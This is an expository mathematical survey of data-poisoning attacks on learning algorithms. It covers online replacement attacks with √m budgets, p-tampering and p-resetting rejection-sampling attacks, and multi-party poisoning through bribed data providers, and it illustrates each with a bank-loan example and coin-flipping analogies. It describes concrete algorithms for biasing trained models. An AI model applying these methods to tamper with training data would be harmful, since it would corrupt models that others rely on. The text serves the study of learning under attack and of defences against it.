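If the attacker knows f̂ exactly, the attack always succeeds. A file that would make the bad event impossible multiplies f̂ by 0, so the attacker always replaces it, however small f̂ already was, and f̂ never reaches 0. After the last file, f̂ must be 0 or 1, so it is 1 and the bad event happens.

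The five-toss game shows the rule at work. The bad event is a majority of heads, and μ = 1/2. The best λ, according to the formula derived below, is about 0.53, so the attacker acts when it can multiply f̂ by at least 1.69 or when the actual toss would multiply it by 0.59 or less. Suppose all five tosses come up tails:

| Toss | f̂ before | f̂ if the tail stays | f̂ with a head instead | Decision |
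|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.31 (× 0.63) | 0.69 (× 1.38) | keep |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.13 (× 0.40) | 0.50 (× 1.60) | replace |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.25 (× 0.50) | 0.75 (× 1.50) | replace |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.50 (× 0.67) | 1 (× 1.33) | keep |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0 (× 0) | 1 (× 2.00) | replace |

The final sequence has three heads, and the attacker made three replacements, which is the fewest possible when all the tosses are tails. On some other sequences, the attacker makes more replacements than necessary. For example, if the tosses are T T H H H, it replaces the second one, although the sequence would have reached three heads anyway. Averaged over all 32 sequences, the attacker makes 27/32 ≈ 0.84 replacements, compared with 0.72 for an offline attacker who sees all five tosses first.

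To bound the number of replacements in general, we follow ln(1/f̂), which starts at ln(1/μ) and ends at 0. Each replacement makes it at least λ lower than it would otherwise have been. Files that the attacker keeps tend to raise it a little. This is because an honest file leaves the average of f̂ unchanged, but the average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average, so ln f̂ tends to drift downwards. The attacker intervenes whenever f̂ could change by a factor of e^λ or more in either direction, and for the remaining changes Hoeffding's lemma limits the drift to λ²/2 per file. If K is the number of replacements, adding up all m files gives

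λ · E[K] − m · λ²/2 ≤ ln(1/μ).

Dividing by λ gives E[K] ≤ ln(1/μ)/λ + mλ/2. This bound is smallest when λ = √(2 · ln(1/μ)/m), where it equals √(2m · ln(1/μ)), twice the average budget in the existence theorem.

For the bank, λ is about 0.03, so the attacker acts when a file can change f̂ by about 3% of its current value. At the start, f̂ is 1%, so the threshold is a shift of about 0.03 percentage points. The table compares average budgets for 10,000 files. The last column is for a 99% success rate, and the other two are for certain success.

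| μ | Existence theorem | MUCIO with exact f̂ | Attack with a fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59 | 118 | 921 |
| 10% | 107 | 215 | 4,604 |
| 1% | 152 | 303 | more than 10,000 |
| 0.01% | 215 | 429 | more than 10,000 |

An attacker with a maximum budget needs a bound on the chance that K is large. Here the proof adds one file at a time and follows the average of 1/f̂ instead of its logarithm. The result is

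Pr[K ≥ k] ≤ (1/μ) · e^(mλ² − kλ).

With λ = k/(2m), the right-hand side becomes (1/μ) · e^(−k²/(4m)), which is Talagrand's bound with 4m in place of m. A maximum budget of 2√(m · ln(1/(μγ))) therefore succeeds on all but a share γ of training sets. For the bank this is 607 files, twice the 303 of the existence theorem. (The paper's own closing formula for this budget multiplies two logarithms where its main theorem adds them. The figure of 607 follows from the bound on K.)

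The existence theorem's budget is optimal up to a constant factor, so MUCIO's is too. A polynomial-time online attacker therefore needs at most about twice the theorem's budget for an offline attacker with unlimited time.

### What the attacker has to compute

The argument so far assumes that the attacker knows f̂ exactly, but in reality the attacker has to estimate it by sampling. Estimating a probability p to within 1% of its value takes about 10,000/p samples, and each sample is a full training run. If f̂ became extremely small, the attacker could no longer estimate it in polynomial time.

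MUCIO therefore includes a rule for giving up. The attacker stops tampering if f̂ falls below μ · e^(−s) for a chosen s. This rarely happens, because ln f̂ drifts down by at most λ²/2 per file on average and no kept file lowers it by more than λ, so Azuma's inequality applies again. Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody choose

s = ln(1/μ) + 2√(ln(2m/γ) · ln(1/μ)),

which is enough to keep the total failure rate below γ. The product of the two logarithms may look worrying, but 2√(ab) is never more than a + b. So e^s is at most 2m/(γμ²), and the attacker never has to estimate a probability below γμ³/(2m). The number of samples is therefore polynomial in m, 1/μ and 1/γ.

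For the bank, the attacker gives up when f̂ falls to about 8 in a trillion. Even at the starting value of 1%, a single estimate with a 1% relative error takes about a million training runs, and the attacker needs new estimates for every file. The attack with a fixed threshold is no more practical, since Mahloujifar and Mahmoody bound its running time by a formula that grows with the twelfth power of m. Nobody would run either algorithm against a large model, but they show that a defence can't rely on the general claim that failing training sets are hard to find. A defence that relies on this difficulty would have to exploit something about the particular learner that makes the attacker's sampling too slow, which is harder to do when the learner takes little compute to train.

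The requirement that μ be non-negligible cannot be dropped for an attacker who only runs the learner and observes the result. Suppose the bank's learner approves the applicant only if the first 100 serial numbers follow one secret pattern of odd and even. Then μ = 2^(−100), and the attacker needs to replace only about 50 files on average, but would need around 2^100 training runs to discover the pattern. Until then, every run ends in a refusal, and the attacker learns almost nothing from it.

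The limit on μ protects confidence better than it protects single inputs. When a failure of confidence is exponentially unlikely, a polynomial-time attacker may be unable to find the failing training sets that the existence theorem guarantees. But MUCIO covers errors on a chosen instance if they shrink only polynomially in m.

### Why searching nearby fails

MUCIO trains the learner on data that the attacker could never submit. A more obvious attack would replace a few hundred files in the honest training set at random, train on the result, and repeat until the bad event occurs. *Computational Concentration of Measure* proves that this kind of search takes exponential time.

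Take the learner that approves the applicant when at least 5,117 of 10,000 serial numbers are odd, and suppose an honest training set has 5,000. Replacing 303 random files with fresh ones typically changes the count by only about 12, so fewer than one attempt in 10^19 raises it by the 117 the attacker needs. An attacker who knows that odd numbers help would plant them on purpose, but the learner could instead have a secret preference for odd or even at each position and approve when enough files match. Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody use failure regions of this kind, with μ = 1/2, to prove a limit on any attacker who lists polynomially many candidate training sets before testing any of them. Such an attacker cannot do substantially better than the 50% chance it started with, even if the candidates may differ from the honest set in m^0.99 positions.

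Choosing each test based on earlier results does not help an attacker that tests only training sets within its budget. The search ends at the first test that produces the bad event, so every earlier test must have failed to produce it. The attacker could therefore have fixed its list in advance by assuming that each test would fail, and the same limit applies.

An attacker therefore has to test training sets outside its budget. MUCIO does this by filling all the remaining positions with fresh files. Such a set may differ in thousands of places from the one the attacker finally submits, but testing it helps show how a single file affects the probability of approval. In a majority vote over 10,000 serial numbers with secret preferences, a file that matches its position's preference makes approval about 0.8 percentage points more likely than one that doesn't. About 100,000 training runs for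 each of the two options are enough to detect this difference, so the attacker can learn the preferences one position at a time.

### Data that respond to the attack

Unlike the existence proof, MUCIO also works when later examples depend on earlier ones, provided that honest data keep responding to whatever the attacker has planted. Bank data are like this, because a bank sees repayment records only for the loans it grants, and earlier records influence which loans it grants. The budget is the same as for independent files. Even if all 10,000 files are copies of the first, an online attacker needs to replace only the first, because the others don't exist yet and will copy the planted file.

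Some files may also be more expensive to replace than others. Let αᵢ be the cost of replacing file i, in units chosen so that the squares of all the costs average 1. MUCIO then uses the factor e^(λαᵢ) for file i, and the same formulas bound the total cost instead of the number of files replaced. Suppose half of the bank's files cost 1.4 units each and the other half cost 0.2 because the bank guards them less carefully. The average cost of guaranteeing approval is still at most 303 units, and the attacker needs a larger gain before it replaces an expensive file.

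### Later work on coin flipping

Tauman Kalai and colleagues allowed each party only one message. Haitner and Karidi-Heller (2020), in *A Tight Lower Bound on Adaptively Secure Full-Information Coin Flip*, removed this restriction and showed that about √n corruptions can bias any protocol, regardless of its number of rounds. Their attacker again decides whether to corrupt a party before hearing its next message, so it can bias the outcome in only one direction, which it cannot choose. Because a corrupted party may speak many times, the closest parallel in training is an attacker who takes over a data provider and controls everything it supplies.

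Etesami, Gao, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2021) studied attackers who replace fewer than √n of n messages. If the outcome is the majority vote of n fair coin tosses, an attacker who replaces k of them can raise the probability of a chosen result from 50% by about 0.8 · k/√n, so ten replacements among 10,000 tosses add about 8 percentage points. They showed that a polynomial-time attacker who sees each message before deciding whether to replace it can achieve a gain of the same order, k/√n, against any protocol with one message per party. A poisoning attacker who replaces far fewer than √m of m training examples therefore still gains an advantage proportional to the number replaced.

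*Improved Bounds for Coin Flipping, Leader Election, and Random Selection* (2025) studies coalitions of cheating players. The best known protocols can withstand a coalition containing a constant share of all n players, and they need about log* n rounds, where log* n is the number of times one must take the logarithm of n to bring it down to 1 or less. For 10,000 players that is four rounds. The paper proves lower bounds that essentially match this number of rounds, although these protocols let players send messages of unlimited length. A learner cannot easily use this protection, because it relies on honest players reacting to one another over several rounds, which ordinary training examples do not do.

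## What if chance decides which examples the attacker controls?

In the √m theorem, the attacker chooses which examples to replace, but many real attackers can't. Suppose the bank assigns each loan file at random to one of a hundred data-entry clerks, and one of the clerks works for the applicant. That clerk can replace any file they are assigned with another true record, but can't touch the rest. This is p-tampering with p = 1%. The attack is online, meaning that the clerk knows the earlier files, including those already replaced, but not the later ones.

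Unlike an attacker with a limited number of replacements, the clerk gains nothing from reading a file before deciding whether to replace it. The clerk controls the file either way, and can draw a fresh one from the honest source to use in place of the unread file.

Mahloujifar and Mahmoody's 2017 attack and its successors raise the probability of any bad event this way, but only by an amount of order p. In the bank example, they guarantee that the clerk can raise that probability from 1% to about 1.01%.

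### From weak random bits to training examples

These attacks grew out of the question of whether biased random bits can be turned into fair ones. Cryptography needs fair bits, but physical sources tend to produce biased ones. In 1986 Miklos Santha and Umesh Vazirani modelled an imperfect source in which each bit, given all the earlier ones, equals 1 with a probability between (1 − δ)/2 and (1 + δ)/2. They proved that no fixed function can turn a long string of such bits into one nearly fair bit, because for every function, some source of this kind biases the output by an amount of order δ.

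Mahloujifar and Mahmoody credit Reingold, Vadhan and Wigderson with a simple proof. It starts with a function that outputs 1 on exactly half of all strings, and makes each of those strings (1 + δ)/(1 − δ) times as likely as each of the others. The function then outputs 1 with probability (1 + δ)/2. The source still meets Santha and Vazirani's condition, because the probabilities of any two beginnings of the same length differ by at most that factor of (1 + δ)/(1 − δ).

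If an attacker controls a fair bit with probability p, the bit equals 1 with a probability between (1 − p)/2 and (1 + p)/2, so p-tampering with bits produces a source of this kind with δ = p. *On the Impossibility of Cryptography with Tamperable Randomness* (Austrin, Chung and colleagues, 2014) turned this into an efficient attack. The attacker is a virus that can read everything on a device but alter each random bit only with probability p. Such a virus can break any encryption scheme, commitment scheme or zero-knowledge proof with an advantage of order p.

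One version of the virus picks a random value for the current bit, completes the string at random and evaluates the function, then keeps or flips the bit depending on the result. This doesn't work on training examples, because a loan file has no opposite. Treating each file as a string of bits doesn't help much either. If a file has 1,000 bits and the clerk controls 1% of files, the matching attack on single bits has a p of only about 0.001%, and its guaranteed gain shrinks accordingly. The reduction also requires fair bits, and the bits in a loan file aren't fair.

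### One completion and at most one redraw

Mahloujifar and Mahmoody replaced the flip with a redraw. In their one-rejection attack, the clerk does the following for each file they control:

1. Draw a candidate file from the honest source.
2. Complete the training set with honest draws, train the learner and check for the bad event.
3. If the bad event happens, insert the candidate. Otherwise discard it and insert a second honest draw without testing it.

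If the outcome f is a number between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no, the clerk keeps the candidate with probability f.

Suppose the attacker controls the first toss in the five-toss game, where the bad event is a majority of heads. A head leads to a majority with probability 11/16 and a tail with probability 5/16. The attacker inserts a head if the first draw is a head and passes the test (probability 1/2 × 11/16), or if the first draw fails and the second is a head (probability 1/2 × 1/2). The attacker therefore inserts a head with probability 19/32, or about 59%, which raises the running failure probability from 50% to 53.5% on average.

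In general, let a be the running failure probability before a file arrives and b its value once a particular file is in place. The clerk inserts that file with its honest probability multiplied by 1 + b − a, because the file passes the test with probability b, and the first candidate fails and the clerk redraws with probability 1 − a. A controlled file therefore raises the failure probability by V on average, where V is the variance of b over honest draws. In the coin game, b is 3/16 above or below a, so V = 9/256, or about 3.5 percentage points, as before. The clerk controls each file only with probability p, so the average gain per file is p · V.

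On honest data, the average values of V at each position add up to Var(f), the variance of f. If this also held for tampered data, the total gain would be exactly p · Var(f). But the attack changes which training sets occur and may lead to situations where V is smaller.

For a yes/no event, the way around this is to follow the square of the running failure probability as well. Let μ′ be the probability of the bad event under attack. The average square starts at μ² and ends at μ′, because 0 and 1 are their own squares. Each file raises the average of the running failure probability by p · V, and it raises the average square by at most (1 + 2p) · V. Adding up all the files gives

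μ′ − μ² ≤ ((1 + 2p)/p) · (μ′ − μ), and therefore μ′ − μ ≥ (p/(1 + p)) · μ(1 − μ).

For the clerk, this means an increase from 1% to at least 1.0098%. For outcomes between 0 and 1, the proof is longer and the bound is weaker. The conference version claimed a gain of 2p/(3 + 4p) times the variance, which the full version corrected to p/(3 + 5p).

The one-rejection attack needs only one training run for each controlled file, about 100 for the clerk. The clerk doesn't need to know p, and the guarantee still holds if the probability of control varies between files, as long as it never falls below p. For yes/no events, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody gave a greedier attack that draws many candidates per file and raises the event's probability by almost p · μ(1 − μ)/(1 − p(1 − μ)). For outcomes between 0 and 1, they could match this gain only with an attack that takes exponential time.

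### A rule that reweights whole training sets

In *Learning under p-Tampering Attacks*, Mahloujifar and colleagues achieved the stronger gain in polynomial time for every outcome between 0 and 1. Their attacker may reject more than one candidate. With a and b as before, the clerk draws a candidate and rejects it with probability

r = (1 − b) / (1 + (1 − p)(1 − a)).

After each rejection, the clerk draws a new candidate and applies the same rule, until one is accepted. If a candidate makes the bad event likely, its b is large and its chance of rejection is small.

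The analysis first finds how often each file ends up in a given position. A file with value b survives a round with probability 1 − r, and dividing this by the average survival probability shows that the clerk inserts the file with its honest probability multiplied by

(b + (1 − p)(1 − a)) / (1 − p(1 − a)).

But the clerk controls the position only with probability p, and the honest file stays with probability 1 − p. Combining the two cases, the file appears in that position with its honest probability multiplied by

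(1 − p + p·b) / (1 − p + p·a).

The value b after one file is the value a before the next. When we multiply these factors over all m positions, every numerator therefore cancels against the following denominator. The attack makes a complete training set z

(1 − p + p·f(z)) / (1 − p + p·μ)

times as likely as it was under honest sampling.

Consider the sequence H T T H H in the coin game. Its running failure probability goes from 0.5 to 0.6875, 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and finally 1. With p = 20%, the quantity 1 − p + p·f̂ takes the values 0.9, 0.9375, 0.9, 0.85, 0.9 and 1. The five factors are the ratios of each value to the one before it, so the intermediate values cancel and the product is 1/0.9. The sequence therefore becomes about 11% more likely, as does every other sequence with a majority of heads. There are 16 such sequences, and each of the other 16 becomes about 11% less likely. The chance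 of a majority of heads rises from 50% to 55.6%.

The last step is to average f over the reweighted training sets. The new mean is ((1 − p)·μ + p·E[f²]) / (1 − p + p·μ), and because E[f²] = Var(f) + μ², this equals

μ + p · Var(f) / (1 − p + p·μ).

For a yes/no event, Var(f) = μ(1 − μ), and the formula simplifies to

μ′ = μ / (1 − p(1 − μ)).

If μ = 0.1 and p = 0.1, then μ′ = 0.1/0.91 ≈ 0.110, so an attacker who controls a tenth of the data raises the failure probability by about one percentage point. To double a small failure probability with this attack, the attacker must control p = 1/(2(1 − μ)) of the data, which is slightly more than half.

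The rule as stated is not a polynomial-time algorithm, because it uses the exact values of a and b and its loop can repeat without limit. Mahloujifar and colleagues estimate these values from random completions and stop the loop after a fixed number of rejections. The attacker then inserts a fresh draw without testing it. Each round ends in rejection with probability at most 1/(2 − p), so for the clerk the chance of twenty rejections in a row is at most about one in a million.

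The estimates need only a small absolute error. Every file's probability stays at least 1 − p times its honest value, so a small error in a or b can change the file's factor only slightly. MUCIO, which compares f̂ with its own current value, needs a small relative error and a rule for giving up.

These errors add up over m files, however, and the clerk's gain is tiny. By the proof's accounting, keeping the loss to a tenth of that gain requires each estimate to be accurate to better than one in ten million, which takes more than 10^16 training runs. The exact rule would raise the clerk's chance from 1% to 1.0100%, while the one-rejection attack guarantees 1.0098% with about 100 runs. The difference is larger when p is large. At p = 50%, the exact rule guarantees 1.98% and the one-rejection attack guarantees 1.33%.

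### Why the gain depends on the variance

If f is the same on every training set, as it is for a learner that ignores its data, no attack on the data can change it. This is true however chance picks the attacker's positions. *Universal Multi-Party Poisoning Attacks* (2018) notes this for a more general model, in which p-tampering is the case where the positions are independent. Any guaranteed gain must therefore shrink to zero as the variance of f does.

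The attack weights each training set's probability by 1 − p + p·f, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. This raises the mean of f by p · Var(f), the covariance between f and the weight, divided by the average weight. If f barely varies, all training sets receive nearly the same weight, so the mean barely changes.

Suppose a randomised learner approves the applicant with probability 40% on half of all training sets and 60% on the other half. Across training sets, this probability has an average of 50% and a variance of 0.01, so the attack with p = 10% adds only about 0.1 percentage points. For a deterministic learner with the same average, the variance is 0.25 and the attack adds 2.6 points. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody conclude that any randomised defence that provably resists their attack must start by bounding this variance.

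The attack of Mahloujifar and colleagues always gains at least p · Var(f), since the denominator 1 − p + p·μ is at most 1. No attack can guarantee a gain of c · p · Var(f) in every case for a constant c greater than 1. Suppose the bad event depends only on the first file and has probability μ. Controlling that file helps the attacker only when the honest file would have avoided the event, so the best possible gain is p(1 − μ). This is 1/μ times p · Var(f), so c can't exceed 1/μ. This limit is about 1.01 at μ = 99% and approaches 1 as μ does. An attack may still gain much more when μ is small, but a bound that uses only p and the variance can't guarantee it.

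### An attacker who can only redraw

The one-rejection attack needs at most two honest draws for a position, and the original file could be the first. Mahloujifar and colleagues call this restricted form p-resetting. With probability p, the attacker may discard an example and have the honest source draw a replacement, which the attacker must accept.

The idea came from research on Bitcoin. Bentov, Gabizon and Zuckerman asked in 2016 whether the public blockchain could serve as a source of fair random bits. Miners compete to produce each new block, and Mahloujifar and colleagues explain that an adversary with a share p of the computing power has a chance p of obtaining the next one. The adversary can then discard that block, and someone produces a different one. The attack by Bentov and colleagues achieves a gain of p/12 when the blocks are uniformly random and the function outputs 0 and 1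 equally often, but its running time is exponential in the length of a block.

The improved resetting attack works for any distribution of examples and runs in polynomial time. It discards the current example with probability (1 − b)/(1 + p·a) and accepts the replacement untested. The same cancellation makes each training set (1 + p·f(z))/(1 + p·μ) times as likely as before, so the mean of f becomes

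μ + p · Var(f) / (1 + p·μ).

For a yes/no event this is μ(1 + p)/(1 + p·μ), which is less than 2μ for any p. The table compares the two attacks.

| Failure probability μ | Share controlled p | After p-tampering | After p-resetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 1.01% | 1.01% |
| 1% | 10% | 1.11% | 1.10% |
| 1% | 50% | 1.98% | 1.49% |
| 10% | 10% | 10.99% | 10.89% |
| 10% | 50% | 18.2% | 14.3% |
| 50% | 10% | 52.6% | 52.4% |
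| 50% | 50% | 66.7% | 60.0% |

When p is small, resetting is almost as effective as repeated rejection. It uses at most one extra file for each position the attacker controls, so an attacker who picks files from a pool of true records needs only about (1 + p) · m of them, or 10,100 for the bank. An attacker who keeps rejecting may need many more.

A resetting attacker also does less damage than a p-tampering attacker when honest data contain mistakes. Suppose 2% of the bank's honest files carry a wrong label. A p-tampering attacker with p = 10% who may insert anything the honest source could produce can raise the share of wrong labels to nearly 12%. A resetting attacker gets at most two draws per controlled position and can raise it only to 2.2%.

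### Random against chosen positions

An attacker who can choose which 303 of the bank's 10,000 files to control, about 3%, succeeds at least 99% of the time, and the required share shrinks as m grows. If chance picks the 3%, the attacker's success probability is guaranteed to rise only from 1% to 1.03%, and more data doesn't improve this guarantee. Three learners show how much of the difference comes from choosing the files. Each approves the applicant with probability 1% if nobody tampers with the data, and the attacker whose files are picked by chance uses the best possible strategy against each.

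| The learner approves if | Attacker with a random 1% of files | Average replacements for certain success, if the attacker chooses |
|---|---|---|
| the first file has a property that 1% of files share | 1.99% | 0.99 |
| no file belongs to a rare kind, which makes up one in 2,172 | 1.05% | 4.6 |
| at least 5,117 serial numbers are odd | 9% | 117 |

An attacker who can choose which files to control can easily attack the first two learners, because a handful of files decides the outcome. A random attacker controls each decisive file with a probability of only 1%, and controlling a hundred others doesn't help. For the first learner, the gain is p(1 − μ) whatever the size of the training set. So no attack can guarantee a gain larger than order p when chance assigns the positions.

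The second learner is even harder for the random attacker to influence. Its figure of 1.05% equals μ^(1−p), the level that a later attack guarantees against every learner. That attack redraws until a random completion produces the bad event. Controlling whole examples can help an attacker less than controlling single bits. In a similar learner with μ = 50%, where the bad event is the absence of a rare kind of file, an attacker with a random 1% of files can add at most about 0.35 percentage points. For a function of fair bits that outputs 1 half the time, the attack of Austrin and colleagues adds half a point. The gain is smaller with files because the attacker usually replaces one that wasn't of the rare kind anyway, whereas choosing the value of a fair bit changes its distribution a lot.

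Every file has a small effect on the third learner, so random control is much less of a handicap. The attacker plants odd serial numbers wherever possible, but half the controlled files would have had one already. Controlling 100 random files raises the chance of approval to 9%, compared with 37% for an attacker who replaces 100 even numbers of their choice. To reach 99%, the random attacker must control about 465 files on average, while the other needs at most 233 replacements. In both cases, the share of files required shrinks as 1/√m. The guarantee of 1.01% is therefore what an attacker can count on without knowing anything about the learner's weaknesses, and it can greatly understate the danger to a particular learner.

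Random control also leaves the rest of the data intact. The files that reach the other 99 clerks are still a random sample of about 9,900, which is one reason many learning problems stay learnable under p-tampering. An attacker who reads files before choosing which ones to control can bias that sample. If the attacker removes every file of the rare kind, the remaining files are all genuine, but the learner can't tell from them that the rare kind exists.

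## What if the attacker controls some of the data providers?

Training data often arrive in blocks, because each hospital, branch office or phone supplies a whole set of records. Suppose 100 branches send the bank 100 loan files each, and the applicant has bribed ten branch managers. The applicant now controls 1,000 files, a tenth of the total, but they all come from the same ten branches, whereas the crooked clerk's files were scattered at random.

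*Universal Multi-Party Poisoning Attacks* (Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed, ICML 2019) shows that, against any learner, an attacker who controls a share q of the data providers can raise the probability of any bad event from μ to at least μ^(1−q), up to an error that the attacker can make as small as they like with more computing. For example, if the event has a 20% chance without an attack and the attacker controls 10 of 100 providers, they can raise that chance to at least about 0.2^0.9, or 23.5%. An earlier version of the paper appeared in 2018 as *Multi-party Poisoning through Generalized p-Tampering*.

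Taking logarithms gives ln(1/μ′) = (1 − q) · ln(1/μ), where μ′ is the probability under attack. An attacker who controls half the providers therefore halves this logarithm, which raises a failure probability of one in a million to one in a thousand, and one of 1% to 10%.

### Providers, messages and statistical distance

In this setting, m providers send n messages in total. In each round one provider broadcasts a message, such as a labelled example, and an aggregator then turns all the messages into a trained model. For the bank, m is now the number of branches (100) and n is the number of files (10,000). Each provider has its own honest distribution, so one branch may lend to farmers and another to students.

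A (k, p)-poisoning attacker picks k providers before training starts. Whenever one of them sends a message, the attacker may replace its honest distribution with another within statistical distance p. The statistical distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. If 80% of a branch's honest files record a repayment, and the bribed manager raises this to 85% without changing anything else, the distance is 0.05. A manager who sends an honest file with probability 1 − p, and anything otherwise, also stays within distance p.

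When p = 1, the attacker fully controls the k providers. When k = m, every provider is slightly unreliable, and p-tampering is a special case of this setting. The attack in the theorem sends only messages that an honest provider could have sent, so all its labels are correct.

The limit p applies to each message, given everything sent so far, so a provider's whole contribution can be much further than p from an honest one. A manager who tampers with each of 100 files with probability 1% changes at least one of them 63% of the time, so the 100 files together can lie at a distance of up to 0.63 from an honest set. Mahloujifar and colleagues note that their results also hold if a provider sends many files in one message and p limits the distance for the whole batch.

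### Why the p-tampering proof fails

In p-tampering, the attacker controls the next file with probability p regardless of what has happened before, so each file adds p · V to the failure probability on average. This no longer holds when the attacker controls whole providers, because earlier messages are evidence about which providers the attacker controls.

Suppose two branches send one file each, and the bad event happens only if both files are of a rare kind. An honest branch sends the rare kind with probability 10%, so without an attacker the bad event has probability μ = 1%. Now suppose an attacker controls one branch, chosen by a coin toss, and always sends the rare kind from it. The bad event then happens 10% of the time. If a separate coin toss decided whether the attacker controlled each branch, it would happen 30% of the time. The difference arises because the second file matters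 only if the first is rare, and a first branch the attacker controls is ten times as likely to send a rare file as an honest one. When the second file matters, the attacker therefore controls it with probability 1/11, or 9%, instead of 50%.

### Repeated rejection sampling

The attack that handles this correlation is simple. For each message that a bribed provider has to send, the attacker does the following:

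1. With probability 1 − p, let the provider send an honest message and skip the other steps.
2. Draw a candidate from the provider's honest source, complete the remaining messages with honest draws, train the model and check for the bad event.
3. If the bad event happens, send the candidate. Otherwise discard it and return to step 2.

Haitner and Omri had used this rule in 2014 to attack coin flipping between two parties. Ben-Or and Linial had already proved a version of the bound μ^(1−k/m) for yes/no outcomes and attackers with unlimited computing power, using a more complicated argument.

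The proof first considers a single message. Let a be the running failure probability before the message is sent, and b its value after a particular candidate is sent. A trial draws that candidate with its honest probability and then passes with probability b, and a trial's overall chance of passing is a. The attacker therefore sends the candidate with b/a times its honest probability. If the attacker controls the first toss in the five-toss game, it sends a head with probability 1/2 × (11/16)/(1/2) = 11/16, or 69%, compared with 59% for the one-rejection attack.

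An attacker who controlled every message would multiply the probability of a complete sequence z by all these ratios. The ratios cancel as they did for p-tampering and leave f(z)/μ. Sequences that avoid the bad event get probability zero, and the rest become 1/μ times as likely. The data then have the same distribution as honest data from the runs in which training fails.

When the attacker controls only some of the messages, the ratios do not cancel. For the sequence H T T H H in the coin game, the five ratios are 1.375, 0.727, 0.5, 2 and 2, and their product is 2, or 1/μ. If the attacker controls one randomly chosen toss, the sequence's probability is multiplied by one of these ratios, which average 1.32.

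The average of positive numbers is at least their geometric mean (the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means), which for five numbers is the fifth root of their product. The product here is 2, so the average is at least 2^(1/5) ≈ 1.15, whatever the individual ratios are.

The same step works for any random set S of controlled messages, provided each message belongs to S with probability q. Write rᵢ for the ratio of message i. Then

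average over S of (the product of rᵢ for i in S) ≥ (r₁ · r₂ · … · rₙ)^q = (f(z)/μ)^q.

In the geometric mean, the exponent of each rᵢ is the total probability of the sets that contain message i. This total is q for every message, even if control of different messages is correlated, so the proof does not require the messages to be controlled independently.

Each sequence z with f(z) = 1 becomes at least μ^(−q) times as likely on average. Together, these sequences originally had probability μ, so they now have probability at least μ · μ^(−q) = μ^(1−q). In the coin game with one random toss under control, q = 1/5, so the guaranteed probability is 0.5^0.8, or 57.4%. The attack actually reaches 61.3%, and an attacker who always sends heads reaches 68.8%.

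To apply this to providers, suppose k of the m providers are chosen at random and the attacker can tamper with each of their messages with probability p. The attacker then controls each message with probability q = p · k/m, as the proof requires. The bound holds on average over all sets of k providers, so at least one set reaches it, and the attacker can pick that set before training.

Finding the set is not very hard. No set can succeed more than 100% of the time, so at least about 1% of the sets must have a success rate no more than one percentage point below the average. An attacker who tries 460 random sets has about a 99% chance of finding one of these, though measuring how well each set works takes additional computation.

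The proof covers the case where the attacker controls each file independently with probability p (p-tampering), so it also improves on the earlier guarantee for that case. The table compares the two guarantees for yes/no events.

| Failure probability μ | Share controlled | Earlier p-tampering guarantee | Repeated rejection, μ^(1−q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 1.01% | 1.05% |
| 1% | 10% | 1.11% | 1.58% |
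| 1% | 50% | 1.98% | 10% |
| 10% | 10% | 10.99% | 12.6% |
| 10% | 50% | 18.2% | 31.6% |
| 50% | 10% | 52.6% | 53.6% |

The new bound helps most when failures are rare and the attacker controls much of the data. Unlike under p-tampering, it also makes no difference whether we treat a file as one message or split it into a thousand bits, because the attacker controls either all of a file's bits or none of them, and so still controls each bit with probability q.

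For an outcome f between 0 and 1, the attacker accepts a candidate with probability f, and the same steps raise the mean of f from μ to μ^(−q) · E[f^(1+q)]. The gain is at least q · Var(f) / 2, but it can be tiny. Suppose the bank's model mislabels 5% of applicants on average, and this figure varies by about one percentage point between honest training sets. By the formula for the new mean, an attacker with q = 10% is guaranteed to add only about 0.01 percentage points to the average error.

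The yes/no version requires a deterministic aggregator. Mahloujifar and colleagues suggest extending it to randomised aggregators by having the providers send random bits with their data. The attacker then sees those bits as they arrive and controls the ones from its own providers.

### A learner that allows no more

When p = 1, no attack can guarantee more than μ^(1−q). Suppose each of m branches sends one batch of files, and the learner approves the applicant only if no batch contains a certain warning sign. An honest batch lacks the sign with probability β, so μ = β^m. An attacker who controls k branches can keep the sign out of their batches but cannot affect the other m − k. The learner then approves the applicant with probability β^(m−k) = μ^(1−k/m), which equals the bound because q = k/m.

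With m = 100 and μ = 20%, each honest batch contains the sign about 1.6% of the time. An attacker who controls ten branches can raise the chance of approval to at most 23.5%. *A Tight Lower Bound on Adaptively Secure Full-Information Coin Flip* describes a similar protocol, in which every party sends a bit that is 0 with probability 1/n and the output is 1 only if all the bits are 1.

This learner also refutes a stronger claim in the 2018 preprint, that the attack adds q(1 − μ) to the failure probability. For μ = 20% and q = 10%, that would give 28%. The preprint derives μ^(1−q) correctly but then replaces it with μ + q(1 − μ), which is too large. A correct simplification has an extra factor of μ, making the probability at least μ + q · μ(1 − μ), or 21.6% here. The ICML version omits the claim and states the bound as μ^(1−q).

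For p below 1, the attacker can do better than the theorem guarantees. A bribed branch only has to remove the 1.6% of batches that contain the warning sign, which changes its distribution by a distance of 0.016. With p = 0.016 and ten branches, q is 0.16% and the theorem guarantees only a rise from 20% to 20.05%, but the attacker still gets the full 23.5%. The definition lets the attacker concentrate the small permitted change on the outcomes that matter, while the attack in the proof spreads it evenly.

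### The number of training runs

The loop would never end if an honest branch had already made the bad event impossible, so Mahloujifar and colleagues cap the number of trials, as in the p-tampering attack. To stay within ε of μ^(1−q), their proof allows

16 · ln(2n/ε) / (ε²μ²)

trials for each message. With n = 10,000, ε = 0.05 and μ = 0.1, this is about 8 million, and every trial is a full training run. The ten branches send 1,000 files between them, so the whole attack could take 8 billion runs.

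Many messages need far fewer trials than the cap allows. If the running failure probability is a, the attacker needs 1/a trials on average, which is only ten at the start. The cap matters once honest files have made the bad event very unlikely. The proof follows the attack until a drops below (εμ/4)², here about 1.6 in a million, and counts sequences that go lower as lost to the attacker.

For a yes/no event, this floor is much lower than necessary. Once a falls below δ, honest data produce the bad event with probability at most δ, so giving up on these sequences lowers the attacker's probability of success by at most δ/μ. A floor of εμ/2 is then enough, and the cap shrinks to 2 · ln(2n/ε)/(εμ), or about 5,200 trials.

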